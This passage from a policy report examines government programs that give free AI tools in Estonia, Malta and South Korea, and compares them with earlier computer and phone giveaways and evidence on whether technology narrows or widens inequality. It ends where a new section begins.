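These trials suggest what the timetable, the tool and the teacher each contribute. The timetable got pupils to use the tool, which free access alone often fails to do. The tool can add to learning even without a teacher, as at Middlebury, but those students were unusually well prepared and had little else to do. How the tool responds also matters, since the difference between giving hints and giving answers in Turkey was about as large as the average benefit of AI across the 14 studies. The teacher's contribution is the least certain, because none of these trials varied what the teacher did while keeping the AI the same.

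A trial in Sierra Leone could separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the teaching by adding two groups. The first would have the same four-step lessons, pairs and devices as the Gemini classes, but with ordinary digital exercises in place of Gemini. The second would use Gemini for the same number of hours, with an adult present only to keep order. Comparing the Gemini classes with the first group would show the effect of the AI, and comparing them with the second would show the effect of the teaching. Testing all the pupils again a few months later, without AI, would show how much of each effect lasted.

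## Estonia, Malta and South Korea: free AI for whole populations

Three governments have begun to offer free AI to a whole age group or a whole country, before trials have settled what such offers achieve. Estonia gives upper secondary pupils a tutor-like version of ChatGPT, and Malta gives residents a year of OpenAI's paid service. South Korea has promised everyone free chatbots and AI agents, which carry out tasks such as bookings and payments. So far there are some figures on take-up, nearly all from Estonia, but none on learning, income or political participation.

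| | Estonia | Malta | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people get | Tutor-like app for pupils, premium chatbots for teachers | ChatGPT Plus | Chatbots and agents without usage limits |
| Who can have it | Upper secondary pupils and teachers | Citizens and residents | Everyone |
| For how long | Three-year pilot | One year | No end date announced |
| Condition | None beyond attending or teaching at a school | Completing a course | None |
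| Who pays | Education ministry and private partners | Terms undisclosed | Government and operators |
| Whose models | OpenAI's, plus Google's for teachers | OpenAI's | At least half of them Korean |

### Estonia starts with its teachers

Estonia's program, AI Leap, is named after Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into the country's schools in the 1990s. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* describes it as a three-year pilot. The first year, 2025–26, covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with roughly 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and about 4,900 teachers. A case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, puts that year's budget at €4 million, or about €160 per pupil and teacher covered. The education ministry paid half, and private partners such as the telecom company Telia paid the rest.

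Unlike One Laptop per Child, AI Leap prepared teachers before it gave pupils anything. From August 2025, every upper secondary teacher could get free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and schools set up groups where teachers compared what worked in their lessons. By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated their accounts, up from 59% in December.

Estonian pupils got the AI app, called Iti, in late January 2026, later than planned. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) gives September 1, 2025 as the planned date, but schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until the law changed that December.

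OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built Iti on top of ChatGPT. When a pupil asks for an essay about Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes one, while Iti first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for a good tutor, such as getting pupils to plan, explain their reasoning and catch their own mistakes. The developers keep testing the app against these criteria. Iti answers only in Estonian, except in language lessons. OpenAI is not allowed to train its models on the conversations.

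### One pupil in five each week

By March 2026, about two months after the release, 7,700 of the 20,000 eligible pupils (about 39%) had activated accounts. Just under half of those, or about 19% of eligible pupils, used the app each week. By comparison, most pupils in rural Peru's program schools used a computer at school in a typical week.

Unlike the Peruvian children, most Estonian pupils already had what the program offered, or something close to it. Apolitical reports that between 64% and 90% used commercial chatbots for schoolwork. The higher figure matches a study from early 2024 that Piret Oppi, a manager at AI Leap, cites in *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. Ten months later, 47% of teachers in the same study had never used AI in their work. By spring 2026, 95% of nearly 800 teachers in AI Leap's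 own survey had used it, although teachers who answer such a survey may be keener on AI than the rest.

Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, says the aim is to give pupils "a pedagogically guided alternative" to commercial AI, not to increase use for its own sake. If that is the aim, the program succeeds to the extent that pupils use Iti instead of ordinary chatbots for their work. The account figures do not measure this, because a pupil who opens Iti once a week in class may still have ChatGPT write essays at home.

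Opinions of Iti are mixed. About 900 pupils tested the app in late 2025 and liked being asked questions. Later ratings were worse, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's November 2026 report on its work with education ministries. The 182 people who rated Iti gave it an average of 3.07 out of 5, and the share unlikely to recommend it was 27.5 percentage points larger than the share eager to do so.

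Pupils may learn a lot from Iti even if they rate it poorly. A tutor that asks questions demands more effort than a chatbot that answers them, but it may teach more, as the Turkish trial suggests. Ratings still matter for take-up, because an Estonian pupil who finds Iti annoying can open another chatbot, whereas pupils in Sierra Leone were timetabled to use the tutor.

### Differences between schools

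Helis Luks, a student who interned at AI Leap, interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April 2026. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) reports that the biggest surprise was how much the schools differed. At some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password, while at others the management had decided early on to make more use of AI.

Use of Iti also varied, mainly because some pupils had heard more about it and were more interested than others. Pupils said that it explained things well, but some found its questions too simple. Its refusal to give answers made some pupils think and irritated others. Many pupils saw using AI as a sign of laziness, and a few feared that it would make them stupid. Five schools are too few to show how common any of this is, and an intern is not a neutral observer. But the interviews make it plausible that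 the national average of 19% combines schools where many pupils use Iti with schools where hardly any do.

In autumn 2026, AI Leap expanded to vocational schools and to basic schools, which teach younger children. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that the younger pupils do not get Iti yet and that the program is focusing on their teachers. Visak acknowledges that these pupils already use AI on a massive scale, so for now they will keep using chatbots not designed for schools.

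### A risk analysis and an unfinished trial

The foundation that runs AI Leap commissioned a risk analysis from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. Between January and June 2026, the experts interviewed the people behind the program and studied its documents to identify possible harms. They did not measure actual harms.

AI Leap lists 12 risks that experts identified. Some concern learning, such as less honest schoolwork, less reliable grades and a weaker relationship between teachers and pupils. Others come from relying on a foreign supplier, which might raise its prices beyond what the state can comfortably pay, suffer a breakdown, or supply an app whose values conflict with Estonia's. The experts also warned that an app built in Estonia on Estonian infrastructure might be worse and less secure.

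Their central conclusion is that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals guide the technology. Few people would disagree with that, and it does not settle whether the program is worth its cost. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), the foundation says it is already reducing several of the risks, for example by working with the Institute of the Estonian Language to check how well the models handle Estonian language and culture.

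The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are studying nearly 20,000 pupils aged 16 to 18 in a randomized trial meant to measure the effects on learning. They are using standardized tests, records of conversations with the app, and measures of motivation and persistence. Apolitical expected findings before the end of 2026, but according to Park, the November report still contained no measured learning outcomes.

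OpenAI's description of the trial does not specify what differs between the groups. This matters because every pupil in the program has had access to Iti since January, so there are no similar pupils without it to compare them with. Uruguay's laptop program had the same problem. Researchers can still randomize something else, such as when pupils start, which version of the app they use or how strongly their teachers encourage it, but each of these would test something narrower than whether having Iti helps.

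### Malta's year of ChatGPT Plus

Malta's program, AI for All, began in May 2026. Anyone registered with the national online identity system, including Maltese citizens abroad, can take a free University of Malta course on what AI can and cannot do and how to use it responsibly. People who complete it get ChatGPT Plus for 12 months.

The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the financial terms are secret. At the retail price of $20 a month, a year's subscriptions for the roughly 574,000 eligible residents would cost about $138 million. The government is presumably paying far less, because OpenAI's costs are lower and many people will not finish the course. No enrollment or completion figures seem to be public.

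Like the quizzes in Beijing, the course could give people a reason to explore a tool they have never tried. In the earlier formula, this should raise the share of users who do something productive. But the course may lower take-up, because it takes time, and the people least comfortable with computers are probably the most likely to give up or never enroll.

The terms after the first year are unclear. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* notes that when the program began, neither the economy minister nor OpenAI said what would happen next. The government could keep paying, or people could pay for themselves or return to the free version. Part of the money came from a €100 million digital fund that the government had budgeted for one year.

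Pierre-Carl Langlais, a French AI researcher, compares the offer to the free credits that Amazon and Microsoft used to win cloud customers, "and then", he says, "you're locked". Some Maltese users will probably pay to continue, as some of the encouraged students in Beijing did, but ChatGPT Plus costs more than four times what those students paid.

### South Korea's domestic alternative

In July 2026 South Korea's science ministry announced a free AI service for everyone in the country, without usage limits. According to Koh (2026), in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, the service is meant to reduce reliance on foreign AI and narrow the digital divide. Foreign companies strictly limit their free versions, and they can raise prices or withdraw a service at will.

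The ministry chose three consortia to run the service, led by the telecom companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, owner of the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk. *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) describes their plans. Kakao will put its agent inside KakaoTalk, so people won't have to install or learn anything new. KT will combine a general agent with services for education, finance, shopping and dealing with the government. SK Telecom will offer agents by phone call and text message for people who find apps difficult. Its plan is therefore the most promising of the three for reaching people who do not use AI now.

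None of the services had started when the ministry presented these plans in September. The ministry had postponed the test version from late September to October and promised a full launch by the end of the year. Kakao aimed for 5 million monthly users by December and 10 million by the end of 2027.

The rules allow foreign AI. *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) reports that at least half of the models in a service must be independently trained Korean models, and at least 30% of its use must go to Korean models from other companies. The second rule prevents an operator from using the program only to promote its own model.

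Paying for unlimited use may be harder. The government planned to lend each operator 256 Nvidia B200 chips, expected the operators to match this with their own investment, and promised to help with running costs from 2027. Nam estimates that 256 chips could serve about 18.4 million people a day. This assumes that each chip, running a medium-sized model, produces about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. It also assumes that each person asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens in reply to each, and that peak demand is six times the average.

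That may be enough for a country where about 23 million people, or 44.5% of the population, use generative AI, but the estimate assumes short questions and an efficient model. Some Korean companies are developing models several times larger, and agents would need more computing power than chatbots because they work through many steps to complete one task. If the average person used 20,000 tokens a day instead of 2,000, the same chips could serve only 1.8 million people. The operators would then have to find more money, use weaker models or give up the promise of unlimited use.

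### Who uses AI without a program

Looking at who adopts AI without such programs helps show whom the programs would need to reach. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used web browsing records from American home computers to find which households had tried ChatGPT.

| Households that had ever used ChatGPT | Late 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
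| Middle income | 8.1% | 14.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Young | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Middle-aged | 11.3% | 21.0% |
| Old | 6.3% | 10.6% |

Blank and colleagues conclude that the gaps are, if anything, growing. They did grow in percentage points, from 4.9 to 7.0 between high and low incomes and from 7.8 to 13.5 between young and old. But the relative income gap narrowed. High-income households were 1.7 times as likely as low-income ones to have used ChatGPT in late 2023 and 1.5 times as likely a year later. The ratio between young and old hardly changed. Gaps in percentage points usually widen early in the spread of a new technology and narrow once most of the leading group has it, so figures from 2024 are a poor guide to the gaps today. The records also leave out phones, which probably makes the income gap look larger than it was, since poorer households are more likely to go online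 only by phone.

These gaps opened even though anyone with an internet connection could use a version of ChatGPT for free, so price alone cannot explain them. People's existing online habits seem to be part of the explanation. Blank and colleagues measured how much of each household's browsing in 2021 was on sites that ChatGPT could partly replace, such as encyclopedias, study aids and job boards. By late 2024, 20% of households in the top third for such browsing had tried ChatGPT, compared with 12% in the bottom third.

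The study also estimates what households gained. Those that adopted ChatGPT used it mostly around productive tasks, such as studying or looking for work, yet they spent no more time on such tasks overall and more time on leisure sites. Blank and colleagues interpret this as a benefit, with ChatGPT making productive tasks about twice as efficient and people using the time they saved for leisure. But the efficiency estimate comes from an economic model. The data cover only how long people spent on tasks, so they alone cannot show whether households learned more or found better jobs.

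Differences between countries are hard to measure because surveys ask different questions. Blank and colleagues cite research showing that women and lower-paid workers in Denmark are less likely to use ChatGPT. Among European teenagers, use is already so common that access can hardly be the main obstacle. In spring 2026 the think tank ThinkYoung surveyed 5,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries. It found that 79% said they had used AI for homework, but only 47% had received guidance on how to do so. Among pupils without a teacher's guidance, 36% had AI do an assignment for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance, although teachers who give guidance may differ in other ways too. OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* concludes that teachers become more important as AI becomes more capable, which is nearly the opposite of what OLPC's founders believed about laptops.

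### What subscribers get

Most people use AI without paying for it. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) cites Bank of America Institute data showing that about 3% of American households paid for AI in February 2026, roughly a tenth more than a year earlier.

A free user could then send ChatGPT's default model 10 messages every five hours before dropping to a weaker model. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus could send up to 1,280 a day, more than 25 times the 48 or so that a free user could send by using the allowance around the clock. The limit hardly matters to someone who asks three questions a day, but it does to someone halfway through a long legal form or a set of business accounts. Subscribers also get more advanced models and can build custom versions of ChatGPT, such as a language tutor. OpenAI has been testing advertisements on free users and on subscribers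 to a cheaper plan called Go.

Nick Turley, who leads ChatGPT at OpenAI, expects that it will always have a free version. He does not promise one for its successor, an agent that would work in the background on a person's behalf and might cost too much to give away. The free product could then improve every year and still fall further behind the best paid one.

The three programs would change this in different ways. Malta's program moves people from the free version to a paid one, but only for a year. South Korea promises agents and unlimited use, which other companies reserve for subscribers, though perhaps with weaker models. Estonia gives pupils a tool designed for learning, which helps only those who would otherwise have used a chatbot less suited to learning, or none at all.

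### What the programs would have to measure

OpenAI's November report acknowledges that accounts, use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. It advises governments to commission independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse. Nobody has yet measured the main outcomes in any of the three countries: whether Estonian pupils know more when they work without AI, whether Maltese residents earn more, whether Koreans get more from public services, and whether the people who started out behind are catching up.

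Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, as it would have been in Romania. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, reports that pupils who use chatbots for schoolwork score about 20 points lower in science on the international PISA tests. He warns that this does not show cause and effect. Pupils who struggle with science may ask for help more often.

In Estonia, low take-up would make even a useful app's effect hard to detect. Suppose the 19% of pupils who use Iti weekly each gained 0.19 SD, the average that Contractor and Reyes calculated, and the others gained nothing. Offering the app would then raise the average score by 0.036 SD. A trial that assigned pupils individually would need about 24,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. That is more pupils than the program had in its first year, although adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce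 the number needed. It would be better to choose by lot which classes use Iti in set lessons, as in Sierra Leone, and some months later test all the pupils without letting them use AI. Since the comparison classes would go on using ordinary chatbots, the result would show what Iti adds to those chatbots, which the ministry needs to know before it renews the program.

Malta could randomly choose half of the people who complete the course to get ChatGPT Plus immediately, and give it to the other half a year later. The second group would still have the free version, so the difference between the groups would measure what the subscription adds. To measure the effect of the course, the government would need a separate lottery that invited some residents at random, and would then compare everyone invited with everyone not invited. Researchers could use tax records to follow both groups for years,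 much as California's earnings records were used to follow students at Butte College.

South Korea cannot withhold a universal service from a comparison group, but it can randomly choose whom to encourage to use it. It could call or text a random sample of people who do not use AI and offer to help them apply for a public benefit with an AI agent. Suppose this led an extra 10% of them to use the service, and using it made a person 5 percentage points more likely to receive the benefit. The share of all invited people who receive the benefit would then rise by only half a percentage point. If 10% would have received it anyway, a trial would need about 115,000 people to detect the difference reliably. That is too many to interview, but the government already records who applies for and receives each benefit.

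## What the programs have in common and how AI differs

Most of the programs put the tool into people's hands, but far fewer changed what those people could do.

| Program | What people got | Support | Take-up | Main result | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, rural schools | Offline laptop | Short teacher course | 82% of pupils used a computer at school each week | No gain in mathematics or reading | Poorer pupils, in computer skills only |
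| Uruguay | Laptop and internet | Laptops for teachers too | All public primary pupils | No test-score gain in two years | Possibly poorer households, in income |
| Romania | €200 computer voucher | Free lessons that few families had | Ownership up 55 percentage points | Lower grades, better computer skills | Children with homework rules lost least |
| California | Home computer | None | 81% of pupils had one, 26% without the offer | No measurable gain in pupils' grades or college students' earnings | No clear difference among pupils |
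| Tanzania and Malawi | Smartphone for women | Lesson in using it (Malawi) | 34% kept it to the end (Tanzania) | Consumption up 20% (Tanzania), but cash did as well (Malawi) | Women trained without husbands, in digital skills (Malawi) |
| Chhattisgarh | Smartphone for women | Six months' data, new towers | 61% of women owned one weeks later | No lasting gain in earnings | Husbands, in phone use |
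| Beijing | Software to reach blocked sites | Newsletters and paid quizzes for some | 55% activated it without encouragement | With quizzes, more knowledge but no more activism | Students from poorer and non-Party families |
| Uganda, national service | Text messages to MPs | Radio advertisements | 0.2% of people aware of it wrote | Few replies | Richer, better-educated men wrote most |
| Kenya | GPT-4 business adviser | Tips and warnings | 87% used it | No average effect on sales and profits | Stronger businesses |
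| Argentina | GPT-4.1 assistant | Task and facts already loaded | 84% used it | Much better written answers | Less-schooled adults |
| Sierra Leone | Gemini tutor | Timetabled lessons, trained teachers | 69% attended at least 12 hours | Mathematics scores up 0.26 SD | Stronger pupils |
| Estonia | Tutor-like ChatGPT | Teachers got accounts first | 19% of pupils used it weekly | Learning not yet measured | Not yet known |

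### Where the effects disappeared

The average effect of an offer is the share of people who accept it, multiplied by the share of users who use the tool productively, multiplied by the gain to a productive user. The factors that eliminated the effect differed between programs.

In Peru and Romania, take-up was high but little of the use was productive. Peruvian pupils used software that had little to do with their lessons, and far more Romanian families had games than educational software. In Beijing and Estonia, many people never started.

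Californian pupils did more schoolwork on their free computers, but they could probably have done most of it by hand or on a school computer. In Uganda, voters who texted an MP were using the service as its designers intended, but they got nothing unless the MP answered.

The formula leaves out time, which mattered a great deal for the phones, since few recipients still had theirs after a few years.

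Kenya's average was also close to zero, but for a different reason from Peru's. Most owners used the adviser and acted on its suggestions, which apparently helped some businesses and hurt others. Getting more owners to use it would not have solved that problem.

The researchers arranged productive use in advance, through a paid task in Argentina and a school timetable in Sierra Leone. If only 19% of the pupils in Sierra Leone had used the tutor, as in Estonia, and each of them had gained 0.38 SD (the higher estimate for pupils who completed 12 hours), the average gain would have been 0.07 SD instead of 0.26.

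### Technology as an amplifier

Kentaro Toyama's amplification thesis offers one explanation for all these losses. Its strongest form, in *Communications of the ACM*, is that technology is an amplifier of human intent and capacity, "and only an amplifier". Toyama (2011) explains in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* that technology multiplies what people and institutions can already do and adds nothing of its own, so it has nothing to multiply where ability or good intentions are missing.

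Toyama built the thesis on earlier research in three fields. Philip Agre had argued that the internet does not change politics by itself but can strengthen forces already at work. Mark Warschauer, the critic of One Laptop per Child, had found that computers helped well-run schools but either did nothing for struggling ones or harmed them. In 1970, Phillip Tichenor and colleagues found that better-off people absorbed more information from the mass media, so public information campaigns could widen gaps in knowledge.

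Equal access should therefore widen gaps. Toyama asks readers to imagine an academic and a poor farmer from a remote village who each have 24 hours and an internet-connected computer to raise money for charity. The academic would raise far more because of better education, contacts and confidence. Motivation differs too, since someone whose efforts have rarely brought results has less reason to spend an evening on a language course. In practice, richer people also have better access, because technology costs money and companies design it for customers who can pay.

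His main example is the telecenter, a subsidized internet café that governments and charities opened in poor villages. Supporters expected telecenters to bring distance learning and medical advice, and even to double village incomes. Most could not cover their costs, and many closed within a few years. The best predictor of success was a capable person determined to make the place work.

### Testing the thesis against the cases

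Several results are what Toyama would expect. The AI tutor in Sierra Leone helped stronger pupils most, and the AI adviser in Kenya widened the gap between businesses. Husbands in Chhattisgarh, who already knew more about smartphones, learned more from phones meant for their wives. Peruvian schools gained from the internet as they hired teachers with computer training.

The rural laptop trial in Peru only partly fits Toyama's thesis. Weak schools got no benefit, as the thesis predicts, but better-off pupils did not gain in mathematics or reading either, and poorer pupils gained more computer skill. In Beijing, free software alone mostly served interests the students already had. A few newsletters and small payments then gave many of them a lasting interest in foreign news, with larger effects among students from poorer families. Toyama does recommend investing in people before technology,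 but in Beijing that investment was small and quick.

The Tanzanian trial compared poor women who received smartphones with other poor women, so it cannot show whether they caught up with anyone richer. Their households' consumption rose by a fifth, but that does not refute Toyama's 2011 forecast that mobile phones would go on favoring the rich and powerful without dramatic investment in people and institutions. Toyama also accepts that nearly everyone is able and eager to talk, which a phone makes easier, and that the mobile payment service M-PESA has raised some rural incomes. And since cash did as much for consumption in Malawi, the Tanzanian women may mainly have lacked money.

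A tool can make poor people better off while the gap between rich and poor grows. In a reply to Toyama in Boston Review, one critic argued that rapid technological progress had helped reduce absolute poverty in developing countries from 29% in 1990 to 18% in 2004. This is an important objection to pessimism about technology, but it is consistent with a growing gap.

The result from Argentina contradicts Toyama's claim that technology multiplies the abilities people already have. Multiplying two people's unequal output by the same number above one widens the gap between them, and Toyama expects the more capable person to get the larger multiplier. But the AI assistant closed three-quarters of the gap between more-schooled and less-schooled adults. Cruces and colleagues think it did so by helping people structure a problem, organize an argument and write fluent prose, which less-schooled participants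 found harder. The AI therefore substituted for a missing ability, which Toyama says technology cannot do.

### Whether any result could refute the thesis

A defender could reply that even the less-schooled Argentines knew how to ask for help and paste in an answer, so the assistant amplified that ability. But this defense would work for any result. According to another reply in Boston Review, when a project succeeds, Toyama gives at least part of the credit to the intentions and capacities of the people involved. If we judge people's capacity by whether they succeeded, no result could prove the thesis wrong.

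To test the thesis, researchers have to measure capacity before handing out the tool. The AI trials did this, using schooling in Argentina, sales and profits in Kenya, and mathematics scores in Sierra Leone. The results fit the thesis in Kenya and Sierra Leone but not in Argentina.

Whether a study finds that AI widens gaps between people can depend on which differences between them it measures. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to study how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. They randomly assigned some students to use only the free version of ChatGPT and the others to use anything except a language model. ChatGPT raised scores on average. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained most, but skill in prompting an AI and checking its answers did. Students with little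 of this skill gained little or did worse.

The thesis therefore holds if capacity means skill with AI, but not if it means good grades. The evidence about skill is fairly weak, because the students rated their own skill before the trial. The subject was language models, so those who rated themselves highly may just have been more interested in it.

The evidence better fits the narrower thesis that a tool amplifies the abilities it does not replace. Researchers can test this thesis if they say in advance which abilities a given AI will replace.

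### How a gap can close and then open again

Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model what happens when a technology replaces one ability but not another. A job consists of several tasks, and workers hand a task to the AI only if it does the task better than they can. In a simple two-task version, output is the square root of the product of the two skills.

Suppose the tasks are drafting and judgment. A stronger worker has a drafting skill of 4 and a judgment skill of 9, and a weaker one has skills of 1 and 4. The table shows what happens as an AI that can only draft gets better.

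| AI's drafting skill | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

At first the AI helps only the weaker worker, and the gap in output between the two workers halves. Once the AI drafts better than either worker, both use it, and each improvement in its drafting adds more to the stronger worker's output because that worker has better judgment. The gap then grows beyond its original size, although the ratio between the two outputs stays at 1.5. If the AI's judgment also reached 9, both workers would produce the same amount.

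A trial of one model is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a better one. Benzell and Myers list ten studies of generative AI. Seven found that it narrowed gaps, in work such as legal writing and taxi driving, and three found that it widened them, in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating. These results may not last. Cruces and colleagues warn that more capable AI could weaken or reverse the narrowing they found.

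The model's own weakness is that it assumes people know when the AI is better than they are, so it cannot predict losses like those of the weaker Kenyan businesses. Toyama is wary of such models in general. Hindi (2026), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce wage inequality?*, reports that he dismissed a Stanford model in which AI makes wages more equal, saying it rested on "rickety assumptions". The objection is reasonable for a forecast about wages, but it does not apply to the Argentine trial, which measured what people produced.

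### Why the lesson of the laptops may apply to AI

Toyama thinks the thesis holds for AI too. He says that ChatGPT helps honest writers brainstorm but also helps bad students cheat (*Toyama*, University of Michigan School of Information, 2023). The trials support him on this point. At Middlebury, students who used AI for explanations seemed to learn more than the few who had it write their essays. Estonian pupils can ignore a free tutor, just as Peruvian children ignored 200 free e-books, and Kenyan owners still had to judge which advice suited their shops.

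Educational software has also tended to work best when an institution organized its use. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Handing Out Laptops Is Not Enough to Improve Student Learning* (2025), by researchers who evaluated Peru's laptops, describes a program for disadvantaged fourth graders in Chile. The children spent two 90-minute sessions a week in a computer lab using mathematics software that matched the curriculum, and outside coordinators helped their teachers. The children learned 50% faster.

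*Will AI in education succeed?* (Olsen and Thomas, 2026) cites similar evidence from India. In Delhi, an after-school program with personalized software and a teaching assistant raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi. In Gujarat, pupils did worse when software replaced time with a teacher, but better when they used the same software outside school hours. Extra hours of study probably explain part of these gains. Even so, the Gujarat result suggests that replacing lessons with AI could set pupils back.

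AI may also need better infrastructure than the laptops did. Most AI services need a reliable internet connection, and Olsen and Thomas point out that only about 40% of the world's primary schools had internet access in 2022.

### What AI can do that a laptop could not

One argument against comparing AI with the laptop programs is that the laptops had no software capable of teaching. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMersion*, argue that this is why Peru's program failed. They have built a language tutor from small open-weight models that they say can run offline on a laptop costing about $200, roughly what Peru paid for each XO. The tutor reads a text aloud, discusses it, listens to the learner speak and corrects the learner's writing. They estimate that electricity costs about one US cent per hour of study.

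Better software might not have been enough in Peru. Children in Lima who had a fast internet connection and links to Khan Academy mostly chose entertainment. A tutor that talks might hold a child's attention better than a page of links, but Guo and colleagues have not yet tested their tutor with learners.

There is some evidence that AI can make study more appealing. In the latest version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes report that Middlebury students with AI enjoyed learning more and spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and looking things up. Toyama treats motivation as something people bring to a technology, but here the technology seems to have increased it. The students were in a supervised session, however, with no games to distract them.

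The trials have tested the other differences between AI and laptops unevenly. The Argentine trial provides direct evidence that AI can supply a missing skill, but only for one short written task. The Kenyan trial shows that AI can reach people through an app on phones they already own, which removes the cost of a device. But the researchers recruited participants on Facebook, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are not yet online.

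In 2011, Toyama gave language as one example of unequal access, noting that Africa had more than 2,000 languages but that almost all the software people used there was in European ones. A chatbot that speaks the user's language could remove this barrier and help people who cannot read. In Sierra Leone, where pupils had to type to the tutor, teachers said weak reading or writing held some pupils back. The trial of a voice chatbot in Tanzania should eventually provide better evidence.

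AI can also improve without new hardware. Peru's offline laptops could do little more years later than when they arrived, but a company can give every chatbot user a better model overnight. No trial has followed the same people through a model upgrade to see whether they get more done or whether the gaps between them change. The Kenyan and Argentine trials used GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results may understate what AI can now do for a shopkeeper or an office worker.

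The largest untested difference is that an AI agent can carry out a task instead of giving advice about it. The Kenyan milk seller had to choose from a list of ideas. An agent could find out what the supplier charges, calculate the profit on a half-liter portion, compare other suppliers and place the order. The seller would need less business judgment, and more users might get something useful done. None of the trials in the table gave people such an agent.

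Agents could narrow gaps that chatbots widen, because they would take over some of the judgment as well as the drafting. But Benzell and Myers get complete equality in their model only by assuming that workers are equally good at whatever the AI cannot do. Real shopkeepers also differ in savings, location and customers, so the same decision would still earn some more than others.

### What researchers who compare laptops with AI conclude

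Researchers who have compared AI with the computer giveaways mostly expect it to help only where people get support in using it. The Inter-American Development Bank article says AI could be revolutionary for education, but that children will always need help with new tools. Cueto and colleagues are more cautious in their 2026 summary and treat AI's value in ordinary lessons as a question for research. The specialists who compared OLPC with Hole in the Wall for the World Bank recommend adult guidance, shared devices and tools that work offline.

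UNICEF's *How AI can transform Africa's learning crisis into a development opportunity* cites OLPC and warns that unguided AI could leave pupils and teachers less skilled than before. OLPC's XO laptops hardly posed this risk, since they could not write a child's essay. In *OLPC's Predictable Failure*, Vota (2025) sees AI pilots repeating OLPC's neglect of teachers and insists that teachers, not computers, teach children.

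That was true of the XO but is less clearly true of AI. The Middlebury students learned more with a chatbot and no teacher, though they were unusually well prepared. Olsen and Thomas cite trials in Nigeria and Ghana in which pupils gained from AI tutors while teachers stayed involved. The Nigerian trial had no group that used AI unsupervised, so it cannot show that the teacher was necessary.

Brookings' *How to avoid past edtech pitfalls as we begin using AI* says that AI may be categorically different from earlier technology, but that some of the old problems will probably return. It suggests that AI might do more good by helping experts design and spread methods that do not use AI in the classroom.

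Governments are already acting on different views of how AI compares with computer giveaways. Singer (2026) reports in *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* that El Salvador and Elon Musk's company xAI plan an AI tutoring system for more than a million pupils. Iceland has given chatbots to several hundred teachers for work such as planning lessons, and researchers are studying how the teachers use them. Pupils there will not use the chatbots for now, partly because officials worry that the children would think less for themselves.

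## Whether cheap AI spreads power or concentrates it

Few of the trials measured whether a free tool helped people win against others with opposing interests, which also depends on what the other side gains. The evidence on this comes mostly from courts, markets and the conduct of AI companies, and is much less rigorous than the evidence from the giveaways.

### Why more capability need not mean more power

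Suppose each side's chance of winning a dispute equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. If the weaker side has strength a and the stronger side has strength b, the weaker side wins with probability a/(a + b). Economists use formulas like this to model lawsuits, lobbying and other contests. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| What AI does | Weaker side's strength | Stronger side's strength | Weaker side's chance of winning |
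|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Adds 20 to each side | 30 | 120 | 20% |
| Doubles both sides | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| Doubles the weaker side, quadruples the stronger | 20 | 400 | 5% |

In the last row, the weaker side is twice as capable as before but about half as likely to win. In a trial that measured only capability, this would look like a great success.

The side that gains more in proportion to its starting strength improves its chances of winning. If the two sides start with strengths of 10 and 100, adding 20 to each triples the weaker side's strength but raises the stronger side's by only a fifth. An AI that did the whole job equally well for both would give each a 50% chance. The assistant in Argentina worked somewhat like the added 20, because it helped less-schooled adults more. In Kenya, the weaker businesses did worse even in absolute terms. But neither trial had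 strong participants compete against weak ones.

In an experiment reported in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), AI models of differing ability competed in groups of three, trading a security. A trader's profit rose with its own score on an index of AI capability and fell as the average score of its group rose.

But much of what people want from AI does not involve competing with others. A correct diagnosis is just as useful to a patient if the neighbors get one too, and a family that fills in a benefit form properly may receive the benefit no matter who else applies. The formula matters for lawsuits, negotiations and elections, where one side's gain is largely the other's loss.

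### The case for cheap expertise

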